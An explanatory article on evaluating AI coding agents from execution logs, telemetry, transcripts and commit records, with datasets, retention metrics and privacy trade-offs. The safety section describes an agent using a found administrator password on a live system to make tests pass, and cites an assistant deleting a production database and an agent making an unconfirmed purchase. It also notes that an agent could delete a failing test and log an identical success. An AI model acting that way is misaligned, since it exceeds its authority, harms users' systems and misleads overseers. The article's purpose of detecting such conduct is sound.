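# Execution logs as evaluation data for AI coding agents

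## What coding agents do and what their logs record

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, edits code and runs commands through tools, and uses each result in its next step. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot are well-known examples. As an agent works, the software around it writes an execution log, which records some or all of the user's requests, the commands run, the failures and the resulting code. Because agents mostly do work that somebody wants done, their logs are evidence of how well and how safely they perform in ordinary use.

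The model in a coding agent can only produce text, so it reads and changes files through tool calls, which are written requests to use a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final reply. Everything from the user's message to that reply is one turn, and a series of turns in one conversation is a session.

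Every action passes through the harness, so the harness can record them all. It also shapes what the model can do. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it, and the harness supplies the file access, the permission checks and the loop. A log therefore measures the model and harness together. If a team swaps the model and loosens the permission checks in the same week, it cannot tell from its logs alone which change affected the results.

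### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of login code. This request is the worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, where the first edit succeeds and the example ends with the agent's reply. The version below adds a failed attempt, a commit and a review. Its event names come from Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the manual for the telemetry (structured measurements such as times, counts and success flags) that Claude Code can export. The export is off until someone turns it on, and by default it omits prompts, replies and commands.

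Claude Code records the prompt first. The session transcript contains the sentence as the developer typed it. Telemetry contains a `user_prompt` event with the prompt's time and length (32 characters) but not its text. The event also includes an identifier that Claude Code attaches to every later event until the next prompt, so an analyst can find all the events that resulted from this request.

The agent then runs the test suite, sees three failures, and reads auth.ts and its test file. Each call to the model leaves an event with the model's name, the duration, the estimated cost and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A tool call that goes ahead leaves two events. `tool_decision` records that the call had permission and whether a person, a script or a standing rule gave it. `tool_result` records the tool's name, how long it ran, whether it succeeded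 and how many bytes went in and out. A call that the user refuses leaves only `tool_decision`. The command, the test output and the contents of both files are in the transcript but not in these events.

The agent then edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and one still fails. It makes a second edit, and all three pass. Telemetry should record this as an edit, a failed command with an error category, another edit and a successful command. The same sequence would appear if the agent had deleted the failing test in its second edit, so an analyst needs the transcript or the changed code to tell whether the repair was sound.

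The turn ends with a summary, such as "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." This message marks where the agent stopped, which may not be where it should have stopped. In Bolin's example, the agent says it has added a diagram, and the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed.

Once satisfied, the developer asks the agent to commit the change and open a pull request. A commit is a saved change in the project's history, and a pull request proposes that change to the project for review. Telemetry counts one commit and one pull request. The commit's author, date and changed lines are stored in the project's version history, not in the agent's log, so someone has to connect the two. GitHub does this for the Copilot agent that runs on its servers. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each commit message from that agent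 would link to the session log. The commit names Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

Last, a colleague reviews the pull request, perhaps asks for a change, and merges it. The review comments are stored on the pull request's page and may never reach the agent's log unless someone calls the agent back to act on them. If the fix locks some customers out of their accounts three weeks later, the evidence will be in an incident report in another system.

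### Telemetry, transcripts and outcomes

The bug fix has left three kinds of record, and they answer different questions.

Telemetry without content is good for amounts: how long, how many calls, at what cost, with how many failures. Because it leaves out the users' code and words, a company can study it on a very large scale. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users, all from US regions in the first week of June 2026. They had timestamps, token counts, the names of models and tools, and success or failure flags. They had no prompts, code, model output or tool arguments. Even so, they could describe the size of an ordinary session:

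| Per session | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Model calls | 15 | 40.6 | 100.5 |
| Tool calls | 13 | 43.6 | 111.4 |
| Duration in minutes | 4.2 | 62.6 | 177.8 |

These numbers come from the paper's summary table; a chart in the same paper gives the medians as 19 model calls and 20 tool calls. With either set of medians, the typical session is short. A minority of very long sessions pull the means far above the medians, so few sessions are like the hour-long average. Duration also doesn't measure the agent's work, because in sessions with more than one turn, the agent spent a median of 80.1% of the elapsed time waiting for the user.

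Telemetry also preserves the order of events. Liu and colleagues show one turn in which failed tool calls led to a burst of retries, diagnostics, edits and new builds, totaling 36 model calls and 35 tool calls. The data does not reveal what the user wanted or whether they got it.

Transcripts can answer such questions, or at least provide evidence. A full transcript lets an analyst check what the user asked for, whether the agent followed instructions, whether it ran the tests it claims to have run, and how the user reacted. The two most important public collections here are *SWE-chat* and *AgentLogs*. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 "sessions" from GitHub's cloud agent platform, but it uses the word for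 a single execution of the agent, which is closer to a turn. Its logs contain over 28 million tool calls, too many to read by hand. Studies of transcripts therefore rely on an LLM judge, a language model that labels each transcript using a written rubric, and any labelling mistakes affect the results. Transcripts also expose private code and conversation, so many organisations will have only telemetry to analyse.

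Outcomes are the commits, review comments, merges and incidents that follow the agent's work. They are the best evidence that people accepted the code and that it kept working, but they reveal little about how the agent produced it. Richards and colleagues point out that a pull request does not show which files the agent read, which commands it ran, how it responded when tests failed or how many tokens it used. An analyst needs the log to find out why a maintainer closed one pull request or how many tokens went into a merged one.

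Answering most of the interesting questions requires joining at least two of these records. For example, checking whether agents that ran the tests before committing got more of their code accepted requires both a transcript and a record of the outcome. These joins are fragile. Claude Code gives its telemetry events identifiers that match entries in the transcript, but Anthropic warns that the transcript format is internal and that any release may break a pipeline built on it. *AgentLogs* links its sessions to pull requests but does not collect the commits. *SWE-chat* links sessions to commits and attributes each committed line to the agent or the human.

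### Effectiveness, reliability and safety

People who ask whether a coding agent is good may be asking about its effectiveness, reliability or safety. An agent is effective if it meets the user's goal. In the login example, the goal is that people can log in, and the passing tests are only evidence of that. An agent is reliable if it meets the user's goal consistently, across tasks and on repeated use. It is safe if it stays within its authority and causes no serious harm.

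An average success rate can hide how inconsistent an agent is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of consistency. The evaluator runs each task several times, calculates the share of runs that succeed on that task, p, and averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, because every p is 1 or 0. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs on every task scores 0, because every p is 0.5. Both succeed 50% of the time, but a developer can learn which tasks to give the first agent, while the second is unreliable on all of them. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

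Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their method requires repeated runs of the same task, which logs seldom contain because a developer who has a working fix does not ask for it again. An analyst using logs has to compare requests that are similar but not identical.

An average represents safety even less well. The same authors compute a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtracting the result from 1, with the worst violations given a severity of 1. An agent that destroys a database in one task out of a hundred and commits no other violations would score 0.99. The authors leave safety out of their overall reliability score because including it would obscure rare disasters.

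An agent can do well on one of the three properties and badly on another within a single task. For example, the login tests might fail because a test account lacks a permission. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, uses it to grant the permission on the live system, and then writes a correct fix. The tests pass, the developer commits every line and the reviewer merges the pull request. The task is a success by every measure of effectiveness, but the agent has seriously breached its authority. Default telemetry would record only that a shell command succeeded, while the evidence of the breach is in the text of that command, which the transcript contains. Rabanser and colleagues cite real cases in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

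### Why benchmark scores do not replace logs

Most published claims about coding agents rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that are scored automatically. A typical task is a curated problem with complete instructions and a solution that a program can verify. No developer redirects the agent once it starts.

In ordinary use, developers often ask coding agents for help other than writing code. In *SWE-chat*, the most common specific request was to understand existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for creating new code. In a quarter of sessions, the human wrote all the committed code and the agent only helped in other ways, such as explaining or debugging. A benchmark that scores patches could not evaluate the agent's help in those sessions. Users also change their minds and impose preferences that no test anticipates. In an example from GitHub's *Managing agent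 sessions*, a developer tells Copilot partway through a task to use the project's existing error-handling class instead of writing new code for each case, though both versions might pass the same tests.

*UserSWE* (2026) evaluates agents in multi-turn conversations with users, and it cites two other 2026 benchmarks built around interactive sessions, *SWE-together* and *SWE-interact*. These benchmarks weaken the complaint that benchmarks leave out the developer, but it still has some force. Somebody still chooses the tasks in advance, and where a language model plays the user, the result depends on how well it imitates a real one. *Lost in Simulation*, which *UserSWE* also cites, argues that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones.

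Benchmarks have a known correct outcome, which logs usually lack. Their designers decide beforehand what counts as solved. They can also give two agents the identical task, run it ten times, or make a tool fail on purpose to see how each agent responds. For logged sessions, Baumann and colleagues instead used an LLM judge to rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and the mean was 73.2. Human annotators rated 100 of the sessions and averaged 78.3, so the judge's ratings were at least roughly in line with theirs. But the judge's ratings were based on the conversation and a summary of the tool calls, so a login bug that surfaced only after release could not have lowered them.

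## Collecting logs and choosing the unit of measurement

A log analysis should begin with a claim that someone wants to make, such as "the agent completes most of what our developers ask for". That claim determines what to count, which sessions to include and which fields the harness has to record. An analyst who starts from whatever the tool exports can easily label a number "sessions" or "failures" when it measures something else.

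*Precise Records, Unstable Meanings* (Bosch, 2026) found several cases of this in a twelve-week audit of one coding-agent deployment, which covered 41,495 transcript files and six other streams of telemetry. One of those streams included a "claims ledger" with 28,055 rows. Of these, 27,938 were automatic entries from a retrieval mechanism, and the other 117 were too mixed to establish that the agent had finished any task or got any result right, so it would be a mistake to read the ledger as a list of completed tasks. An anomaly detector had also flagged 20,860 of 31,904 scored turns, about 65%. Nobody had independently labelled those turns, so the 65% measures how often the detector fires and provides very little information about how often the agent failed.

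The audit covers a single system, so it cannot show how common such misreadings are elsewhere, though its arithmetic does show how they arise. Bosch published it without peer review through Hermes Labs, a firm that sells AI reliability services. Bosch proposes a checklist that a claim must pass before anyone acts on it. The table applies the eight headings to the claim about completed requests.

| Heading | Question | Possible answer |
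|---|---|---|
| Producer | What wrote the record? | The harness wrote the transcript; an LLM judge wrote the label |
| Unit | What is one item? | One turn |
| Construct | What does the key word mean? | "Completes" means that the transcript shows the request met |
| Population | Whose work is it? | Two teams with transcript logging switched on |
| Window | Over what period? | 1 to 30 September |
| Denominator | Out of what total? | All turns that a person started, including interrupted ones |
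| Validation | Who checked the label? | Two people labelled 100 turns by hand |
| Sensitivity | Would another reasonable choice change the result? | Recalculate without the interrupted turns |

With these answers, the claim narrows to something like "in September, an LLM judge rated 80% of two teams' turns as completed". This says much less than the original sentence, but the records can support it. Bosch's *Telemetry-to-Claim Gate* adds tests of coverage and linkage, and asks the operator to write down a verdict on each claim. In the audit, one verdict was to relabel the 65% as a property of the detector. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) offers a shorter set of questions for AI evaluations in general: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence connects the two?

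### Units and denominators

The same work can yield different counts depending on the unit. The login fix from the previous section might be one session, three turns, a dozen tool calls, one commit and one pull request. Any of these is a valid unit, but if two studies use the same word for different units, their counts aren't directly comparable.

A session in *AgentLogs* corresponds to a turn in the other collections, and Richards and colleagues call the longer conversation a "task". Its tool calls should therefore be compared with per-turn figures. *AgentLogs* sessions with non-empty logs average 45.6 tool calls, while Copilot averages 7.6 per turn in Liu and colleagues' data. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, report 10.8 per request in their own laboratory's logs, and the totals in *SWE-chat* work out at just under 9 per prompt. GitHub's cloud agent, the one recorded in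 *AgentLogs*, thus makes four to six times as many calls per turn as the agents in the other collections. This is plausible for an agent that starts in a fresh sandbox and works through an assignment alone. Comparing sessions would have hidden the difference, because Copilot sessions in Liu and colleagues' data average 43.6 calls.

Subagents create a similar problem. A subagent is a second agent that handles part of a task for the first. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent used at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. An analyst who counts tool calls per turn has to decide whether the subagent's calls belong to the turn that started it.

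The denominator also matters, because an event that is rare as a share of sessions or calls can account for a large share of tokens or time. Liu and colleagues report that context compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation to make room for more, occurred in 7.8% of sessions but affected 44% of all tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, about 4% of tool calls lasted over a minute, and these calls took about 85% of all tool time.

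Even a simple average should be reported with a description of the sessions it covers. Liu and colleagues give a mean of 40.6 model calls per session, but dividing their total of 760.5 million calls by their 13.5 million sessions gives about 56. Their chart of daily averages shows 22 to 28 calls per session on weekdays. They used a sampled subset for most of the analysis and fuller data for aggregate figures, which may explain some of the gap. A team that treated any one of these figures as normal could conclude that its own agent makes unusually many or few calls, depending on which figure it chose.

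Duration is the least reliable of the easy measurements. The obvious method is to subtract a transcript's first timestamp from its last, but this includes idle time. If a developer asks for a fix at nine in the morning and returns at six in the evening to ask for a small change, the session lasts nine hours but contains perhaps ten minutes of work. Such pauses are common. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median gap between an agent's answer and the next request was about 1.4 minutes, but a few very long gaps raised the mean to 46.7 minutes.

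In Bosch's audit, 87 transcript files appeared to span more than eight hours. After Bosch subtracted the largest gap from each, 46 fell below eight hours. The other 41 may still contain long gaps, so they are not evidence of sustained work either. A file is also not necessarily a session, so Bosch declined to infer session lengths from the files. Baumann and colleagues use a stricter rule when they measure time per committed line, excluding every idle period longer than two minutes. Either rule is defensible, but an analyst has to state the rule alongside the result and try at least one other.

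### Choosing the fields

After fixing the claim and unit, the analyst can list the fields that the harness must record. OpenTelemetry is an open telemetry standard that many monitoring products use, and it has draft names for AI agent activity. Claude Code exports its data through the standard but mostly uses its own names. Anthropic divides the export into metrics (running counts), log events (records of single occurrences), and traces. A trace is a tree of spans, each a timed record of one operation that also identifies the operation that caused it.

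The table sets some of the names in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* beside their nearest equivalents in Claude Code.

| What to record | OpenTelemetry | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `session.id` |
| One run of the agent | `invoke_agent` | `claude_code.interaction` span |
| One tool call | `execute_tool` | `claude_code.tool` span |
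| Failure | `error.type` | Error status on `claude_code.tool.execution` |
| Text of the prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages`, optional | Off unless `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1` |

According to *Claude Code*, a guide by the vendor Last9, log events from the same prompt share an identifier called `prompt.id`. The OpenTelemetry conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that replied, and an analyst should keep both in case they differ. They also have a field for the agent's version, which is needed to tell later whether a change in the results followed an update.

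Under each `claude_code.tool` span, Claude Code records one span for the time spent waiting on a permission decision and another for the execution itself. An analyst can then tell whether a tool call took a long time because a test suite was slow or because the developer was away when the agent asked for approval.

According to Anthropic's documentation, only the spans for model requests, tool executions and hooks (a team's own scripts that run at set points) carry an error status when something fails. The parent `claude_code.tool` span always ends with its status unset, so a search for failures there finds none. A separate setting adds the output of certain tools to the trace, but only when the call returns successfully. The trace therefore omits the output of calls that raise an error, which analysts often most want to read. By default, the trace cuts off outputs at 60 KB.

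OpenTelemetry's agent conventions are still in "Development" status, and the names keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. In version 1.37, for example, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`. OpenTelemetry advises tools built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names unless someone opts in to the new ones. Two agents in the same company may therefore log the same event under different names, and a chart that uses only the old name will show a sudden drop when one of them switches. Storing the convention version with each record makes the drop easy to diagnose.

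### Four collections and the people in them

An analyst who has no logs, or logs from only one team, may use published data for comparison. The four collections below differ more in whose work they contain and what data was removed or could not be obtained than in quality.

| Collection | Size | Whose work | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Almost 18,000 sessions, 707 repositories | Open-source developers who installed a logging tool | Private code; sessions whose output the user abandoned |
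| *AgentLogs* | 635,886 sessions (turns elsewhere), 40,565 repositories | Users of GitHub's cloud agents on public repositories with at least 10 stars | Local and private work; commits; the model's name in 25.3% of sessions |
| Copilot traces | 13.5 million sessions, 3.2 million users | US users of Copilot in Visual Studio and VS Code during one week | Prompts, code, replies, tool arguments and later outcomes |
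| *TraceLab* | 4,265 sessions, 43 developers | A university laboratory using Claude Code and Codex | Prompts, replies, and tool inputs and outputs |

The Copilot traces come closest to ordinary professional use, since nobody had to volunteer or work in public. They are the best of the four for studying the size, timing and cost of agent work. Liu and colleagues found that weekend sessions were fewer but more intensive, averaging 27 to 33 model calls. However, the traces cover only one week, so they cannot show seasonal changes or the effect of a new model.

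*SWE-chat* and *AgentLogs* have the content that the Copilot traces lack, and they obtained it in opposite ways. Developers contribute to *SWE-chat* by publishing records from a logging tool, made by a company called Entire, with their code. Baumann and colleagues describe the contributors as early adopters. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and around 69% involve Claude Code. The results may not apply to a bank with thirty-year-old private code, where an agent could do worse because nobody documented the system, or better because the internal libraries are well organised.

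Richards and colleagues needed no volunteers because GitHub displays the tasks and logs of its cloud agents on public repositories. Their collection includes runs that ended in errors and pull requests that nobody merged, which makes it the better source for studying failure. But its coverage is narrow for its size. GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded workflow runs, and only 2.18% of the popular repositories they searched had any agent tasks.

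Log volume can be a misleading measure of usage. In Richards and colleagues' timeline, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions between 24 November and 8 December were requests for code review, a type that is rare at all other times. This apparent surge probably occurred because GitHub briefly recorded such requests as agent sessions. Richards and colleagues infer this because code review remained a GitHub feature afterwards.

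*TraceLab* is the smallest of the four. Zhu and colleagues collected it from daily work in the SyFI laboratory at the University of Washington to help engineers design faster systems for running models. They acknowledge that it reflects their own projects and habits. They also released the collection software so other groups can produce comparable data. The software may be more useful for evaluation than the traces, which cannot show whether an agent did what the user asked.

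### Linking sessions to commits and reviews

A log can support a claim about results only if it is linked to something outside it. Kovrr's *Closing the Gap* (2026), another vendor's article, argues that an agent's telemetry is not enough evidence on its own because the agent under review writes it and because it records attempts rather than outcomes. The first reason is a little too strong for tools such as Claude Code, where ordinary software writes the events rather than the model. The second reason is right, since a successful `git push` shows only that the code reached the server.

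*SWE-chat* has unusually good links between transcripts and commits. Entire's tool saves each transcript as a series of checkpoints on a dedicated branch of the repository and ties each checkpoint to a commit. Even so, Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously match only 47.7% of sessions to committed lines. A session can produce several commits or share one with other sessions. If two agents and a developer all worked on a login page before a single commit, the tokens, minutes and lines can't be cleanly divided between the sessions.

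Baumann and colleagues therefore leave the ambiguous sessions out when they calculate how much code users kept and what it cost. This is better than guessing, but the excluded sessions probably include more long features and parallel work, so the results describe the simpler part of a collection that was already selective. An analyst who does the same should report the share of sessions matched and compare the matched and unmatched groups on anything visible in both, such as length or number of turns.

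In *AgentLogs*, a task typically has one pull request but may have several sessions, with an average of about 1.75. Suppose a developer sends the agent back three times, each in a new session, before a colleague merges the work. Counting the merge once per session would record four successes for one accepted change, so an agent that needed more attempts would appear more successful. The analyst should instead combine the sessions for each task and count the merge once. *AgentLogs* also does not link events on a pull request's timeline to particular sessions, so an analyst has to work out from the log's contents which attempt satisfied the reviewer.

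A team that controls its own tools can create better links while the work is happening. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes an identifier called `TRACEPARENT` to the shell commands it runs. Test runners and other programs can use it to attach their own records to the same trace, and a small script could copy it into each commit message. The script would work only for commits that the agent makes, because it has no identifier to copy when a developer commits by hand from another window. Matching sessions to human descriptions of the work is also awkward, because Claude Code's telemetry has no attribute that maps reliably to a named session, according to a freeCodeCamp tutorial.

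### Counting the sessions that are missing

*SWE-chat* omits sessions in which the user abandons everything the agent produced, because the tool doesn't publish a transcript without a commit. Some of the worst sessions are therefore the least likely to appear, which affects almost every claim about success. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates both their success ratings and their measures of efficiency.

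They also calculate how much it could matter. The mean rating of 73.2 covers only the sessions they captured. Let *a* be the share of all sessions, captured or not, that users abandoned, and give each of those a score of zero. The mean for all sessions is then (1 − *a*) × 73.2:

| Share abandoned | Mean success rating |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

These rows show how much the headline mean depends on the missing sessions. None is a corrected estimate, because nobody knows the true value of *a*. Zero is also a harsh score, since a developer might learn from a failed attempt what the real problem was, then close the window and fix it unaided. If the missing sessions deserved 50 on average and made up 20% of all sessions, the mean would fall only to 68.6. An analyst can also use the formula to find what share of missing sessions would overturn the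 conclusion. If they all score zero, the mean falls below 50 once users abandon about 32% of sessions.

A company can measure how many sessions are missing from its transcripts by counting sessions when they start, whereas *SWE-chat* could only hypothesize such a gap. Claude Code increments a counter named `claude_code.session.count` at the start of each session. If the counter reads 1,000 for a month and the analyst has 820 transcripts, there are up to 180 sessions to explain. Some will be windows that a developer opened and closed without typing anything, which the analyst can identify from the prompt events. The rest are sessions missing from the transcripts.

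Anthropic's manual describes several ways telemetry can go missing for reasons other than failed work. If the script that supplies login details for a company's collector breaks, the collector receives nothing from that session until the script works again. A developer can switch a signal off unless an administrator has locked the setting. Cloud sessions do not read the settings file on a developer's laptop, so a company that configures only its laptops may never receive data from those sessions. In each case the analyst's dashboard shows fewer sessions and fewer errors, just as it would if developers had used the agent less that week.

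A good dataset therefore keeps a row for every session it knows about and marks what is missing. When Richards and colleagues could not find a session's log for *AgentLogs*, they kept the session with no log entries. Judging from the dataset's averages, roughly 11,000 sessions have empty logs, under 2% of the total. A larger concern is that 25.3% of sessions have no recorded model. Anyone comparing models has to leave these sessions out, and they may differ from the rest.

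### Privacy and the evidence it costs

Transcripts can contain passwords, customer records, private code and anything else a developer typed. Before releasing *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio to find personal details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and TruffleHog to find credentials such as access keys and database addresses. They also excluded repositories whose licences forbid redistribution, and they did not collect images. Automatic filters like these miss things, and a company should run them before its analysts receive the data, because a leaked key is dangerous as soon as someone can read it.

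Removing more from the logs is safer but destroys evidence. Zhu and colleagues strip out the inputs and outputs of every tool call, which leaves timing and cost intact. In the earlier example of an agent that used an administrator's password to get its tests to pass, this would erase the record of the breach. Redacting only the password would keep the command visible, but an analyst might not be able to tell whose password it was. Replacing each secret with a consistent label, such as "credential 3", would still show that the agent took it from one file and used it elsewhere.

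Claude Code has separate switches for logging prompts, tool details and tool content, so a company can choose how much to collect. It could collect plain telemetry from everyone and full transcripts from a smaller group that agrees to it. This would introduce a new selection bias, because people who agree to share transcripts may use the agent differently from those who don't. Comparing the two groups' plain telemetry can show some of the difference.

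Removing prompts does not make telemetry anonymous, however. According to Last9, the event that Claude Code records for each prompt includes the user's email address. Liu and colleagues replaced the identifiers in the Copilot traces with anonymous ones that still link each user's sessions. Richards and colleagues kept GitHub usernames and account creation dates but discarded names, email addresses and profile text. Everything they collected was already public, but a developer who asked an agent for help on an open-source project may not have expected to be included in a research dataset.

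The analyst has good reason to want an identifier for each user, because one person's sessions tend to resemble one another. *SWE-chat*'s sessions come from only 589 users, about 30 each on average, so treating them all as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. A random code for each person lets the analyst correct for this without learning who anyone is, provided that the analyst can't access the list connecting codes to names.

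The same identifier would let a manager rank developers. Anthropic's guide to monitoring Cowork, an agent in its desktop app, suggests grouping costs by account to follow usage across users and teams. Grouping by account is reasonable for a budget but would be badly misleading as a measure of skill, because developers do different work. In *SWE-chat*, the rate of pushback (messages that correct the agent, reject its work or report that it failed) was 74% for prompts about user interfaces, compared with about 46% overall. A manager who took frequent corrections as a sign of poor prompting would underrate interface designers, and perhaps the most careful reviewers too.

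Ranking developers would also make the logs less reliable. Developers who know that corrections count against them have a reason to accept weak code, fix it by hand outside the session, or take difficult problems to a tool that nobody monitors. Each of these would make the agent look better in the data. A company evaluating its agent should therefore report results by type of task or by team, avoid groups so small that colleagues can guess who is in them, and keep the logs out of performance reviews.

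## Measuring how much generated code is kept

Version history shows which of an agent's lines a developer kept, so an analyst can measure retention without having a person or model judge the code. It is harder to decide what a kept line is evidence of.

Acceptance rate was the usual measure of how much generated code developers kept from the earliest AI coding tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) names GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, as the first such tool to be widely adopted. It worked as an autocomplete, suggesting code as the developer typed, which the developer could accept or ignore. Acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. If a tool shows 200 suggestions in a day and the developer accepts 50, the rate is 25%.

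Agents edit files directly, often many times in a turn, rather than offering suggestions in this sense. The closest thing to an acceptance in their logs is permission for an edit. In Claude Code, a standing rule can give that permission, so a team could record 100% acceptance without anyone having read a line. Permission also comes too early to show much about whether the code is kept. In the earlier login fix, the agent's first edit would count as accepted even though it left a test failing. A one-line correction also counts the same as a new 400-line file. The code the developer eventually commits is better evidence.

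### Three ratios from one commit

Baumann and colleagues calculate three ratios for *SWE-chat*. All have the same numerator, the number of agent-written lines that reach the commit unchanged, but different denominators.

Suppose an agent writes 150 lines for a login page, then replaces 50 of them after a test fails. It has now written 200 lines and left 150 in the files. The developer keeps 120 of these, deletes the other 30, adds 80 lines by hand and commits the result.

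| Ratio | Divide the kept agent lines by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-authored share | All lines in the commit | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| Coding efficiency | All lines the agent ever wrote | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| Code survival rate | Lines the agent left at the end | 120 / 150 = 80% |

Two of the results are 60% only by coincidence. If the developer had added 280 lines by hand, the agent-authored share would have fallen to 30%, while efficiency and survival would have stayed the same.

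Agent-authored share describes how the agent and the developer divided the work. It can support a claim like "the agent wrote half the code we committed in September", but it doesn't measure how much generated code was discarded. The agent might have written thousands of lines to get those 120 lines into the commit. An average share can also be far from typical. In *SWE-chat* the mean is 55.3%, but in most sessions the agent wrote either none of the committed code or nearly all of it.

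Efficiency and survival differ because agents rewrite their own code, which is not always the agent's fault. Baumann and colleagues observe that agents typically do this after the user objects and asks for a different implementation. If a developer changes their mind about the layout of the login page, efficiency falls even if the agent followed every instruction. Survival rate is therefore the better measure of how much of the delivered code people wanted. Efficiency is more useful for judging how much of the code somebody paid to generate ended up in use.

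Some companies estimate authorship by asking developers. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* draws on reports from over 400 companies between April and June 2026, and defines AI-authored code as code that AI generated without major human rewrites. DX warns that developers may undercount the work of fully autonomous agents, or overcount if they think that using AI makes them look productive. DX treats the answers as estimates of how much work developers delegate, so they should not be plotted on the same chart as a share calculated from commits.

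### Replaying the session

Entire's logging tool calculates the agent-authored share at the moment of the commit, using snapshots it took during the session. The snapshots do not show which tool call produced a line, or which lines the agent wrote and then replaced. To calculate efficiency and survival, Baumann and colleagues reconstruct each changed file afterwards:

1. They start with the file as it stood in the previous commit and tag every line "base".
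2. They apply the agent's first edit from the transcript and compare the file before and after, line by line. New lines get the tag "agent", and untouched lines keep the tag they had.
3. They repeat this for every later edit in chronological order, counting the agent lines that the agent itself replaces.
4. They compare the final state with the committed file. Agent lines that are still there survived, and the human overwrote or deleted the rest.

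For the login page, the replay would count 150 agent lines after the first edit. The second edit adds 50 lines and removes 50, so the file still has 150, but the running total of lines added rises to 200.

The method needs a full transcript and compares lines as text. If the developer renames a variable that appears in 40 of the agent's lines, all 40 count as lost, even though the developer kept their logic. An automatic formatter can make a whole file count as lost. Agents sometimes change files through shell commands, and a replay built only from edit and write calls would attribute those changes to the human. Baumann and colleagues add that the replay can go wrong when the human and the agent work on the same file at the same time.

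They also audited 100 deletions of agent code to check whether the code had survived in another form. In 92 cases it did not reappear in the commit. In four it came back with few changes, and in another four the committed code showed some similarity to the agent's draft. Text matching thus seems to overstate waste only slightly. Humans deleted 29.8% of all agent-written lines, so if 8% of the deleted lines were in fact reused, efficiency would rise by about 2.4 percentage points.

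However, the audit does not address code that was useful before someone deleted it. For example, an agent may write a short script to reproduce a bug, run it once and find the cause. The script does not belong in the commit, but the replay counts every line of it as waste.

### Retention in SWE-chat

In the September 2026 release, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Efficiency was 44.3% in the April release, but the mix of projects and agents changed between the two releases. The efficiency and survival rates cover only sessions that match cleanly to commits, and they exclude sessions whose output the user abandoned.

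They also exclude human-only sessions, where the human wrote all the committed code. This makes sense when the agent only answered questions. However, if an agent writes 300 lines and the developer replaces them all by hand, that session also counts as human-only, so the average omits its survival rate of zero. An analyst with access to the transcripts should separate sessions in which the agent wrote no code from those in which it wrote code but the developer kept none of it.

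The table compares the coding modes. The cost and time columns are medians per 100 committed lines.

| Coding mode | Efficiency | Survival | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Excluded | Excluded | $1.33 | 7.6 |
| Collaborative | 55.9% | 62.6% | $0.92 | 5.5 |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 69.9% | $2.71 | 10.7 |

Users kept more of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions. The agent may have written better code in those sessions, perhaps because people hand over complete tasks when they expect the agent to handle them. Users may also have checked the code less closely. Baumann and colleagues do not choose between these explanations. The difference is also partly due to how the modes are defined, because a vibe coding session is classified as collaborative if the developer replaces a tenth of the agent's code with their own.

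Other results from the same data give mixed evidence on how closely users checked the code. Users pushed back about as often in vibe coding as in other sessions, so they were at least paying attention to what the agent did. But vibe-coded commits introduced the most vulnerabilities per line, as one would expect if users were reading less of the code.

To test whether higher retention reflects better code, a team could have reviewers examine a random sample of kept code without knowing which sessions it came from. If code from the high-retention sessions needs as many corrections as the rest, quality probably doesn't explain why people kept more of it. Without such a check, a survival rate is evidence of what users committed, but only weak evidence of the code's quality.

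### Cost per committed line

Baumann and colleagues calculate the cost of a session by multiplying the tokens in each model call by the model's price and adding up the calls. They report this cost per 100 committed lines. Vibe coding costs almost three times as much per committed line as collaborative coding, and the gap remains when they adjust for the type of request and the kind of repository. They suggest that human guidance helps agents produce code at lower cost.

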